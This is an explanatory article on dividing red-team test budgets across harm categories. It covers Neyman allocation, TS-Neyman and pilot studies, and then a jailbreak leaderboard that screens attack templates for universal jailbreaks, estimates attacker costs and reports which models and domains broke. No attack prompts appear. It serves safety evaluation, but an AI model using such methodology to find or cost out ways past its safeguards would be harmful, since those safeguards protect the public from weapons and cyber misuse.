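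## Dividing tests to measure failure rates accurately: Neyman allocation and TS-Neyman

An evaluator measuring how often a model fails, rather than collecting successful attacks, needs to send attempts where they reduce uncertainty most. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a formula for dividing a survey's sample this way. It is the best rule for estimating an average, but it can leave a rare harm almost untested.

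### Neyman's rule

In *stratified sampling*, a researcher divides a population into groups, called *strata*, samples each group separately and combines the results with weights chosen in advance. For a red team, each harm category can be a stratum. The overall failure rate is then

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …,

where p is the failure rate in a category and W is its weight. The weights could be equal, or they could reflect each category's share of real requests or its severity.

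A category that gets n random, independent tests adds the following variance to the estimate of the overall rate:

W² × S² / n.

Here S is the standard deviation of a single test's result. For a test that the model either passes or fails, S = √(p(1 − p)). S peaks at 0.5 when the model fails half the time and approaches zero when failures are very rare or almost certain.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, write the benefit of one more test as

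W²S²/n − W²S²/(n + 1) = W²S² / [n(n + 1)].

For large n this is close to (WS/n)². If one category offers a bigger reduction than another, moving a test to it makes the estimate more precise. Such moves stop helping once WS/n is the same in every category, which happens when

n is proportional to W × S.

This is *Neyman allocation*. An evaluator can also assign tests one at a time, always to the category with the largest reduction, which gives the best possible division into whole tests. Morikawa and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

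The formula can also account for cost. If a test in some category costs c, the number of tests in that category should be proportional to W × S / √c. If experts have to read every reply about weapons, and this makes those tests 25 times as expensive as the others, the formula cuts the number of weapons tests by a factor of five relative to the other categories.

### Three harms and 3,000 tests

Suppose a model produces insults on 20% of attempts, helps with fraud on 2% and helps with weapons on 0.1%. The evaluator has 3,000 tests and gives the three harms equal weight. The standard deviations are 0.4, 0.14 and about 0.032, which add up to 0.572. Weapons therefore get 0.032/0.572, or about 5.5%, of the tests.

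| Rule | Insults | Fraud | Weapons | Margin of error on the overall rate | Chance of seeing no weapons failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 points | 37% |
| Neyman allocation | 2,099 | 735 | 166 | 0.68 points | 85% |
| 1,000 for weapons, Neyman for the rest | 1,481 | 519 | 1,000 | 0.79 points | 37% |

Neyman allocation is clearly better than an equal split for estimating the overall failure rate, which is about 7.4%. An equal split would need nearly 5,000 tests to match its precision. But Neyman allocation's 166 weapons tests would find no failures 85% of the time, and that result would rule out only weapons failure rates above about 1.8% (at 95% confidence), which is eighteen times the true rate.

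The formula assigns few tests to weapons because weapons failures hardly affect the average. Missing every one of them would change the estimated overall failure rate by only 0.03 percentage points. Weighting by real use can reduce the number of weapons tests much further. If insults made up 60% of the relevant requests, fraud 39.9% and weapons 0.1%, the formula would give weapons about a third of one test.

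Reserving 1,000 tests for weapons, as in the last row of the table, is an improvement that widens the overall margin by only 0.11 points. The estimate is still more precise than under an equal split. But 1,000 tests could still miss a rare failure. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,000 tests, the whole budget in this example, to bring the chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate below 5%.

### What a severity weight changes

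The evaluator might decide that a weapons failure matters 100 times as much as an insult or a case of fraud. Multiplying the weapons weight by 100 raises the number of weapons tests to about 2,562 and leaves about 324 for insults and 113 for fraud. The chance of seeing no weapons failure drops from 85% to 8%.

Fraud is now the under-tested category. Its 113 tests have a 10% chance of showing no failures, and the margin of error on its failure rate is about 2.6 points, which is larger than the rate itself. The division of tests now minimizes the error in a severity-weighted score, so it is a poor way to estimate the plain average failure rate.

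The weight affects the allocation more than the failure rate does. For rare failures, S is roughly the square root of p, so a harm that is 100 times rarer needs only 10 times the weight to get the same number of tests. In this example, a weight of about 8.5 would give weapons 1,000 tests, the same as an equal split. Raising the weight to 100 would add more than 1,500 tests, and an evaluator has to choose the weight by judging severity.

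### The trouble with a clean pilot

All of these calculations use the true failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. The obvious solution is a two-stage design. The evaluator runs a small pilot with the same number of tests in each category, then puts the pilot's failure rates into Neyman's formula to divide the remaining budget.

Suppose the pilot uses 100 tests per harm and finds no weapons failures, which has a 90% chance of happening. The estimated failure rate and standard deviation are then both zero, so the formula gives weapons no further tests. The severity weight doesn't change this, because 100 times zero is zero. The same thing happens to fraud about 13% of the time. In either case, the final report would show a 0% failure rate for that harm with no apparent uncertainty, based on 100 tests.

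The formula can also give a category too many tests. The pilot has a 9% chance of finding exactly one weapons failure. If it does, the estimated rate is 1%, ten times the true rate, and weapons get about 16% of the remaining tests instead of 5.5%.

Economists have studied this problem in field experiments, where the groups are people who do or don't receive a treatment. Cai and Rafi (2022) proved in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an equal split, even if the main experiment is very large. This tends to happen when the groups are about equally variable or when the outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts is an extreme example of heavy tails.

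*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) reports simulations based on four well-known field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, the average loss of precision from the plug-in formula was infinite in six of nine settings, because a group could get no observations in the main experiment. Few experimenters seem to take this risk. Of 10,905 trials in an economics registry, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using it to decide how to divide people between groups.

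Yamin recommends a more cautious rule, which uses the midpoint of a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation in Neyman's formula. Even if a group's pilot results are all identical, its interval extends above zero, so the group still receives observations. In the simulations, the rule's average loss never exceeded that of an equal split by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 81% of the possible gain in an experiment with several treatments.

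For a total budget of n, Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3). In the example, that would be about 208 of the 3,000 tests, or 69 per harm. This pilot would miss the weapons failures 93% of the time, so an evaluator who followed this advice would also need the cautious rule.

Whether a clean pilot is a reason to test less also depends on the purpose of the testing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that have been tried only a few times and examines which of the unresolved ones deserve more tries, in order to find failures that the first round missed. For that purpose, a category shouldn't get lower priority just because its first few results were clean.

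### How TS-Neyman keeps testing clean categories

TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues at Iowa State University published in June 2026, updates the allocation after every test. It resembles the Thompson sampling in RedTWIZ but draws variances instead of success rates:

1. It tests every category at least twice.
2. For each category, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the variance S².
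3. It draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates how much one more test would reduce the error if that value were correct.
4. It tests the category with the largest reduction, updates that category's distribution and repeats the last two steps.

The distributions include a starting assumption that keeps the estimated variance above zero even for a category with no failures, so the category keeps getting tests, but less and less often. In one setting tested in the paper, this assumption counts as two observations with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a pass-or-fail result. After ten tests without a failure, the distribution centres on a variance of about 0.045, roughly what a 5% failure rate would produce. After 100, it centres on about 0.005, which corresponds to a 0.5% failure rate.

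Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares converge to Neyman's if every category has some variance and the tests are independent. They tried the method on three datasets with budgets of 100 to 2,000 observations. Two were artificial populations with five groups each. One had continuous scores, and the groups in the other had error rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%.

The third data set was CivilComments, a collection of online comments that researchers use to test toxicity classifiers. Here a failure was a comment that a fixed classifier had mislabelled. The comments were sorted into five groups by the classifier's confidence, and the error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident.

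The table compares five rules with an "oracle" that knows the true standard deviations. Each number is a rule's mean squared error divided by the oracle's, so 2 means twice the oracle's error. Each range covers all the budgets.

| Rule | Continuous scores | Artificial errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage pilot | 2.23–3.90 | 3.79–37.9 | 1.32–15.7 |
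| Greedy, using current estimates | 1.69–2.37 | 4.66–78.8 | 1.79–33.6 |
| Gradient method with a minimum share | 1.12–1.45 | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

The values slightly below 1 are probably chance. The two rules that relied on their early estimates did far worse than an equal split. On CivilComments, the two-stage rule had 1.3 times the oracle's error with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000. A group with no failures in the pilot keeps only its few pilot labels, however large the budget, so that group's error does not shrink.

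TS-Neyman stayed close to the oracle throughout. With 2,000 labels on CivilComments, the oracle assigned 703 to the least confident group and TS-Neyman assigned 695, while the greedy rule assigned 1,506. But on this data TS-Neyman improved on an equal split by only 7% to 14%, and the gradient method, which guarantees every group a minimum chance of selection, did nearly as well.

The greedy rule also did better with more starting data, and its error was within 2% of the oracle's when each group began with five observations instead of two. But that experiment used continuous scores. For a harm with a 0.1% failure rate, five tests would almost always show no failures.

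The error rates in these experiments were all at least 2%, so it is unclear how well TS-Neyman would handle a harm that is twenty times rarer. Even if it worked perfectly, it would converge to the 166 weapons tests that Neyman's formula prescribes in the example. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing one average can leave too little budget for groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting a minimum number of tests for each group, publishing how many tests each group received, and choosing subgroup measures in advance.

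### Predicting the variance from other data

Another way to avoid the pilot problem is to estimate the variances without testing the target model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a smaller model as a stand-in. It answered every question ten times, and the researchers sorted the questions into five groups according to how much the answers varied in meaning. They then gave each group a number of tests proportional to

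group size × (√(a(1 − a)) + 0.75),

where a is the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one.

On a set of 3,000 academic questions, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of that under uniform random sampling, averaged over five budgets. An oracle that knew the true standard deviations reached 82.8%, so a better allocation among the same groups could have reduced the error only slightly further. About half of the improvement came from the grouping, since dividing the tests in proportion to group size reduced the error to 91.4%. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

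The added 0.75 ensures that a group still gets tests when the small model always agrees with itself. The correction is large because the square root can never exceed 0.5. Per question, the most uncertain group gets at most 1.67 times as many tests as a group with no apparent uncertainty. If an evaluator added 0.75 to each standard deviation in the three-harm example, weapons would get about 831 tests instead of 166. The overall margin of error would be 0.81 points, which is between the margins for Neyman allocation and an equal split.

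In September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues returned to the subject of pilots in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. They treated each benchmark question as its own stratum and asked how many times a model should answer it. Their data covered six models and 18 groups of questions, and each model answered every question 1,024 times. The table shows the variance of the estimated score as a percentage of the variance when a model answers every question the same number of times.

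| Rule | 8 tries per question | 64 tries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| Plug-in Neyman | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Adapted TS-Neyman (mean squared error) | 88.6% | 67.2% |
| Pooled estimates | 87.2% | 66.4% |

The plug-in rule gained little, even though the researchers chose its pilot size after seeing the results. A question whose pilot answers were all right or all wrong had an estimated variance of zero, so it typically got only the one further try the rule guaranteed. Only a very long pilot protected against this, and the best plug-in designs used 51 to 59 of the 64 tries per question in the pilot, which left few to reallocate.

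Shen and colleagues' own method pools the pilot results from all the questions, so a question with no failures in its pilot gets a variance estimate that draws on the others. The pilot needed only 16 or 17 of the 64 tries. The method did slightly better than an adapted version of TS-Neyman at every budget, even though they had again tuned that version with hindsight. On one of the 107 combinations of model and questions, pooling did up to 2.4% worse than giving every question the same number of tries.

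Pooling might work less well across harms. A benchmark with 100 questions provides plenty of data on how failure rates vary, but a list of fourteen harms provides very little. The failure rate for insults may also be a poor guide to the failure rate for weapons.

### From benchmark questions to attacks

None of these experiments tested an allocation rule on harmful replies from a language model. Liu and colleagues used academic and image questions, Shen and colleagues used mathematics, science and coding, and Yamin used field experiments. The CivilComments experiment comes closest to safety testing, but it measured a classifier's mistakes on existing comments. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured unsafe replies to harmful queries. It samples from a deliberately unsafe model, corrects for the difference and needs 5% of the samples that plain repetition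 would. But its method estimates the risk of each query and doesn't determine how to divide a budget among harms.

Red teaming also violates the assumption of independent random tests, as even ordinary benchmarks do to some extent. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that each benchmark question usually has a single wording and that all the questions come from the same people or process. On eight tasks with seven small models, accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over many rewordings by up to 15 percentage points.

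Kaur gives a correction for tests that come in families:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If testers wrote the 166 weapons prompts as families of ten rewordings with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 87 independent tests. Neyman's formula would need the same correction, because a category full of near-copies needs more tests than its standard deviation suggests.

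Adaptive attacks are harder to correct for. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. The 3,000 messages in the example would then be 30 trials, or ten for each harm under an equal split. Ten trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation, so there would be little point in dividing the budget based on the estimates. An attacker who learns during the test also gets better at eliciting the harms that receive the most attempts, so the allocation can change the failure rates it is supposed to measure.

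A judge's false alarms can distort the allocation under Neyman's rule, as they can with a bandit. With Llama Guard 4's error rates, the observed failure rate for weapons in the three-harm example would be about 11% instead of 0.1%, and the formula would give weapons about 889 tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with many automatic ones to estimate the judge's error rates along with the failure rate. Letting those error rates differ between groups of replies reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method.

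A red team can still use stratified sampling if, as with bandits, it measures failure rates only after it has finished searching for attacks. It would freeze the pool of attacks found for each harm and draw from each pool at random, using a cautious version of Neyman's rule to set the number of draws, with a minimum for each harm. The resulting rates would apply only to attacks like those in the pools, and a skilled attacker who kept adapting could succeed more often.

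## Spending most of the budget on the gravest harms: the AI Security Leaderboard

Neyman's formula assigned the fewest tests to weapons, the rarest and gravest harm in the example. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, made the opposite choice for its AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well AI models resist misuse, launched in July 2026. FAR.AI spends the whole budget on mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, and none on fraud, self-harm, harassment or privacy. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain that developers have put the most work into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too.

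### 360 requests in five domains

The test uses 360 harmful requests, or goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals in each domain are plainly harmful. The other half are technical requests for information that is dangerous even if the user states no bad intention.

With 72 goals, a 75% success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 17 if the 360 goals were spread evenly over fourteen categories. That precision matters because FAR.AI was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attack templates that work on at least 75% of a domain's goals, or 54 of the 72. Someone building a weapon needs answers to many questions, so one reusable template is much more dangerous than a single harmful reply.

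The attack library has 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. An attempt is one attack applied to one goal, sometimes with a scripted follow-up message.

### Screening cheaply, then testing the survivors

Trying 1,500 attacks with 360 goals on four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI used a three-stage funnel instead:

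1. Every attack tries 8 goals in each domain and has to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors try 24 different goals and have to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining attacks try all 72 goals and count as universal if they succeed on at least 54.

An attack advances separately for each model and domain, so it can drop out in biology and continue in cyber. The first stage takes 240,000 attempts, or 11% of the full test, and later stages add attempts only for the attacks that advance. Like a bandit algorithm, the funnel gives more attempts to attacks that have worked. But every domain first gets 12,000 attempts per model regardless of the results, so no domain gets only three attempts, as network attacks apparently did in the RedTWIZ experiment.

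The screening loses few good attacks. If results on different goals were independent, an attack with a 75% success rate would pass both screens about 97% of the time. An attack with a 30% success rate would pass the first screen 19% of the time and both screens less than 1% of the time.

The final stage is less exact, because an attack with a true success rate of 70% would still reach 54 out of 72 about one time in five. The 75% threshold also leaves out a lot of information, as the 10% threshold did in *Jailbreak-Zero*. If every attack succeeded on only 40% of the goals, the model would be recorded as having no universal jailbreaks.

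### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, against 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the two sets of attacks gave similar results about which domains were weak, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. An evaluator could therefore use random attacks to find the weak domains and save the expert's time for measuring how weak they are.

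Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology, where FAR.AI's cost analysis shows no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

The judge may account for part of this. It combined three automatic scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and counted a break only if all three were high enough. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real breaks, including 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. At a 33% miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average and fall short of the bar. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did clear it, but the test was probably stricter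 about what counted as a break in biology than in cyber. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. This is plausible because the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini were similar, but the argument doesn't extend to comparisons between domains, where the miss rates differed.

FAR.AI also sent the models the requests without any attack, and the results are better evidence that biology really is better protected. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, but no more than 3% of the requests in any other domain.

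### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The average cost in the table is the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies.

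Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker screens every candidate attack with 8 attempts and tests those that pass with another 95, because FAR.AI calculates that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 attempts in total. If 10% of candidates pass the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or about 88 cents per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs about $44. If the successful attacks are so similar that they represent only half as many distinct ideas, the estimate doubles to about $88.

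| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

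The two measures can rank the same domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24, but in the table above cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. The second measure penalizes successful attacks that are very similar to one another or only just clear the bar, and either may explain the difference. The order of the models is more stable, and stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the 75% bar and the other settings.

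The announcement also says $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. The report supports a weaker claim, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and none was universal in biology. Both cost measures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

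### When the search finds nothing

FAR.AI's search ended before it found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower bound on the cost of breaking either model. Statisticians call such a result *right-censored*, as with the lifetime of a light bulb that is still burning when a 1,000-hour test ends.

When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, it uses a standard statistical rule to set a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of all such attacks are. An attacker picking at random should therefore expect to try at least 333 candidates. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a minimum cost, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200. The same figure appears in all twelve cells without a universal jailbreak, so readers can't use it to tell whether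 Claude is harder to break than GPT, or whether Grok's biology safeguards are as good as Claude's.

If the sample was representative, the bound still allows up to 0.3% of more than 100 million combinations to work, which is over 300,000 attacks. The $14,200 price applies only to random search. On Grok, the expert's attacks were universal 12 times as often as the random ones, so someone with similar skill might find a jailbreak in Claude or GPT for much less, if the library contains one.

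The library also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the most robust models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said the team had broken every model it had tried. Those were earlier models, but the team kept looking for new attacks, whereas FAR.AI's library was fixed in advance.

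### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

Davies also compared different harms on a single model, which he did not name. Breaking its safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful categories took about ten minutes. Davies called time a rough measure, but imprecision alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. He attributed the gap to companies' investment in guarding against a narrow set of requests.

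Developers concentrate on a few threats. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, covers safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The leaderboard covers the first two, so it mostly tests models where their defences should be strongest.

This makes failures easier to generalize than successes. A model that fails in a domain where its developer has worked hard on safety probably fails in neglected ones too, but one that passes may still be easy to break elsewhere, as Grok 4.5 was outside biology. A clean result for Claude Fable 5 on weapons is therefore reassuring about weapons but provides little evidence about how it handles fraud or harassment.

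Not every model has such gaps. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including terrorism. On Gray Swan's own benchmarks, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon failed at similar rates for chemical weapons (5.7%) and biological weapons (6.2%).

The graver harm isn't always the better defended one, either. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attacks in computing operations instead of dollars. Their main measure is the average computing an attacker has used per request by the time attacks have succeeded on at least half of the requests. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with extra safety training, this amount differed about fivefold between harm categories, with harassment taking the most computing to elicit and cybercrime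 the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that safety training data covers some harms much more thoroughly than others. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the extra training made attacks more efficient than they were on the original model.

Computing is a fairer unit than the number of attempts when one attack method needs far more of it per attempt than another. But the computing an attack needs also rises with the size of the target model. In one comparison, an attack needed 20 times as much computing on a model 15 times as large, so most of the increase came from running the larger model. Comparing harms on the same model avoids this problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) also objects that a single computing total combines resources that attackers face separate limits on, and that outsiders generally can't know how much computing a closed model uses.

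*Risk Under Pressure* also handles censored results less carefully than FAR.AI does. The attacker gets up to ten tries per request. If the attacker has succeeded on fewer than half of the requests by then, the paper records the cost as infinite, although a lower bound would be more accurate. On one model, two attack methods received an infinite cost even though they had succeeded on 42% and 31% of requests.

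### Severity ratings for jailbreaks

FAR.AI and Ehghaghi et al. both count every success equally, whatever the harm. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating for how serious a jailbreak is. The rating is based on how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing*), and a common scale would make those reports easier to compare.

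A draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 scores each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

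Such ratings could justify unequal budgets, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A level 4 jailbreak would count as much as 27 level 1 jailbreaks if "several" means three, or 125 if it means five. An evaluator could use these numbers as severity weights when dividing the tests, but the weights depend heavily on the multiplier, which the draft does not specify.

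Ratings apply to jailbreaks that somebody has already found, but an evaluator has to divide the budget before testing starts. The evaluator would therefore need to predict how severe the failures in each category are likely to be, and those predictions would go out of date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but gets level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

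Anthropic's scale also can't be used to decide how much to spend on cyber compared with other harms, because it covers only cyber jailbreaks and leaves out fraud and scams that involve no malware. Even within cyber, people may disagree about the scores. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to jailbreak reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are.

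The leaderboard covers two parts of such a rating. The 75% bar measures how widely an attack works, and the cost estimate measures how hard the attack is to find. But FAR.AI didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so a universal jailbreak on the leaderboard isn't necessarily a severe one.

### What a concentrated budget leaves out

The results support testing the gravest harms in depth. Only 1.8% of random attacks were universal against Gemini, so a test with 25 random attacks would have found no universal ones nearly two-thirds of the time. Gemini might then have looked as strong as Claude, and missing a weakness of this kind could be catastrophic.

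The objection is that common harms may do more damage in total. If a weapons failure is 10,000 times as serious as a fraud failure but 100,000 times as rare, its expected harm is a tenth as large. Nobody knows these numbers well, and the worst outcomes may be bad enough to justify extra caution. Still, a severity rating alone can't justify leaving fraud out, because it doesn't measure how often fraud happens. A public ranking could also make the imbalance worse, since developers can improve their position by moving safety work from fraud to weapons.

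A small test of the other harms would add little work. By Davies's figures, testers could break thirty easy categories in the five hours they need for biology. On the leaderboard, trying 100 attacks on 8 goals for each of nine other harms would take 7,200 attempts per model, or 12% of the number the first stage already uses. If 5% of the attempts on a harm succeeded, its 800 attempts would produce about 40 breaks, enough to reveal a weakness even if many of them were similar. The rates would be rough, but they would show where a model that resists weapons requests is still easy to break.

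## Comparing harms and combining them into one score: the safety indexes of December 2026

FAR.AI ranks models only on weapons and cyberattacks. Two rankings that cover more harms appeared on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines its results across harms into one score, while Gray Swan publishes a separate score for each of its tests.

### One number from five tests

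Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index uses the company's own versions of four public tests: FORTRESS, on national security and public safety; CyberSecEval, on hacking; OR-Bench, on harmless requests that models tend to refuse; and Iris Safety. A fifth test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

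The index averages two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. These requests involve the same kinds of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing every message that mentions explosives.

The size of that extra weight can decide which model ranks first. *FORTRESS* (2025) reported a risk score out of 100 for each model's answers to harmful prompts, and a second score for how often the model refused their harmless counterparts. The last two columns below are ordinary weighted averages of the two scores, each first subtracted from 100. These averages illustrate the effect of the weights and are not Safety Index results.

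| Model | Risk score | Needless refusals | Average, equal weights | Average, three-quarters on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 41.4 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 75.0 |

With equal weights, o1 leads, but Claude overtakes it when risk gets more than about 69% of the weight. The last row shows that with three-quarters of the weight on risk, a useless model that refuses everything would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 points. A harmonic mean avoids this because it falls to zero when either part is zero.

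Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes refusals easier to mark as right or wrong, but the score doesn't cover several harms that ordinary users are likely to meet. The company plans to add the omitted harms later.

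Combined safety scores are older than this index. In 2024, Stanford's HELM Safety combined several existing tests on one leaderboard, and its version 1.17.0 covers 81 models. One of those tests, Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, has 450 prompts that mix harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Also in 2024, MLCommons, the consortium that developed most of Llama Guard's categories, launched AILuminate, which grades chatbots on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers both, along with a newer jailbreak benchmark at version 0.5. It concludes that this kind of testing is growing but not keeping up with AI's progress and use.

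The AIMS Lab also marks HELM's versions of two older tests, XSTest and HarmBench, as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well. HarmBench has 400 requests, so a 98% refusal rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, and leading models within a point of each other are practically tied.

### Ten categories and three ways to summarize them

Suppose Model A fails on 1% of attempts in each of nine harm categories and on 30% in the tenth, while Model B fails on 4% in each of the ten. A's average failure rate is 3.9% and B's is 4%, so ranking by the average makes A the safer model despite its 30% failure rate in one category.

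| Summary | Model A | Model B | Lower failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten rates | 3.9% | 4% | A |
| Worst category | 30% | 4% | B |
| Weighted average, tenth harm counts 10 times as much | 16.3% | 4% | B |
| Weighted average, tenth harm counts a tenth as much | 1.3% | 4% | A |

A's lead disappears if the tenth harm counts just 1.04 times as much as each of the others, so weighting the harms equally is a strong claim about their severity. Ranking A first may well be sensible if the tenth harm is giving unqualified financial advice, but it is absurd if that harm is biological weapons.

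Scoring a model by its worst category avoids choosing weights but ignores most of the data. A model that failed 30% of the time on all ten harms would tie with A. Small tests also make a model look worse on this measure. If B gets 100 attempts per category, at least one of its ten observed rates will be 7% or higher about two-thirds of the time, by chance alone. Adding categories increases this effect, so a model tested on twenty harms would tend to look less safe than an equally safe model tested on five.

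Safety scores can vary more between types of harm than between models. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found average safety scores from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best, a gap of about 34 points. The twenty models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, a gap of about 71 points. Some of that second gap may come from harder prompts or a stricter standard in the privacy test. Either way, an evaluator could raise every model's overall score just by adding misinformation prompts.

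### Do the same models win on every harm?

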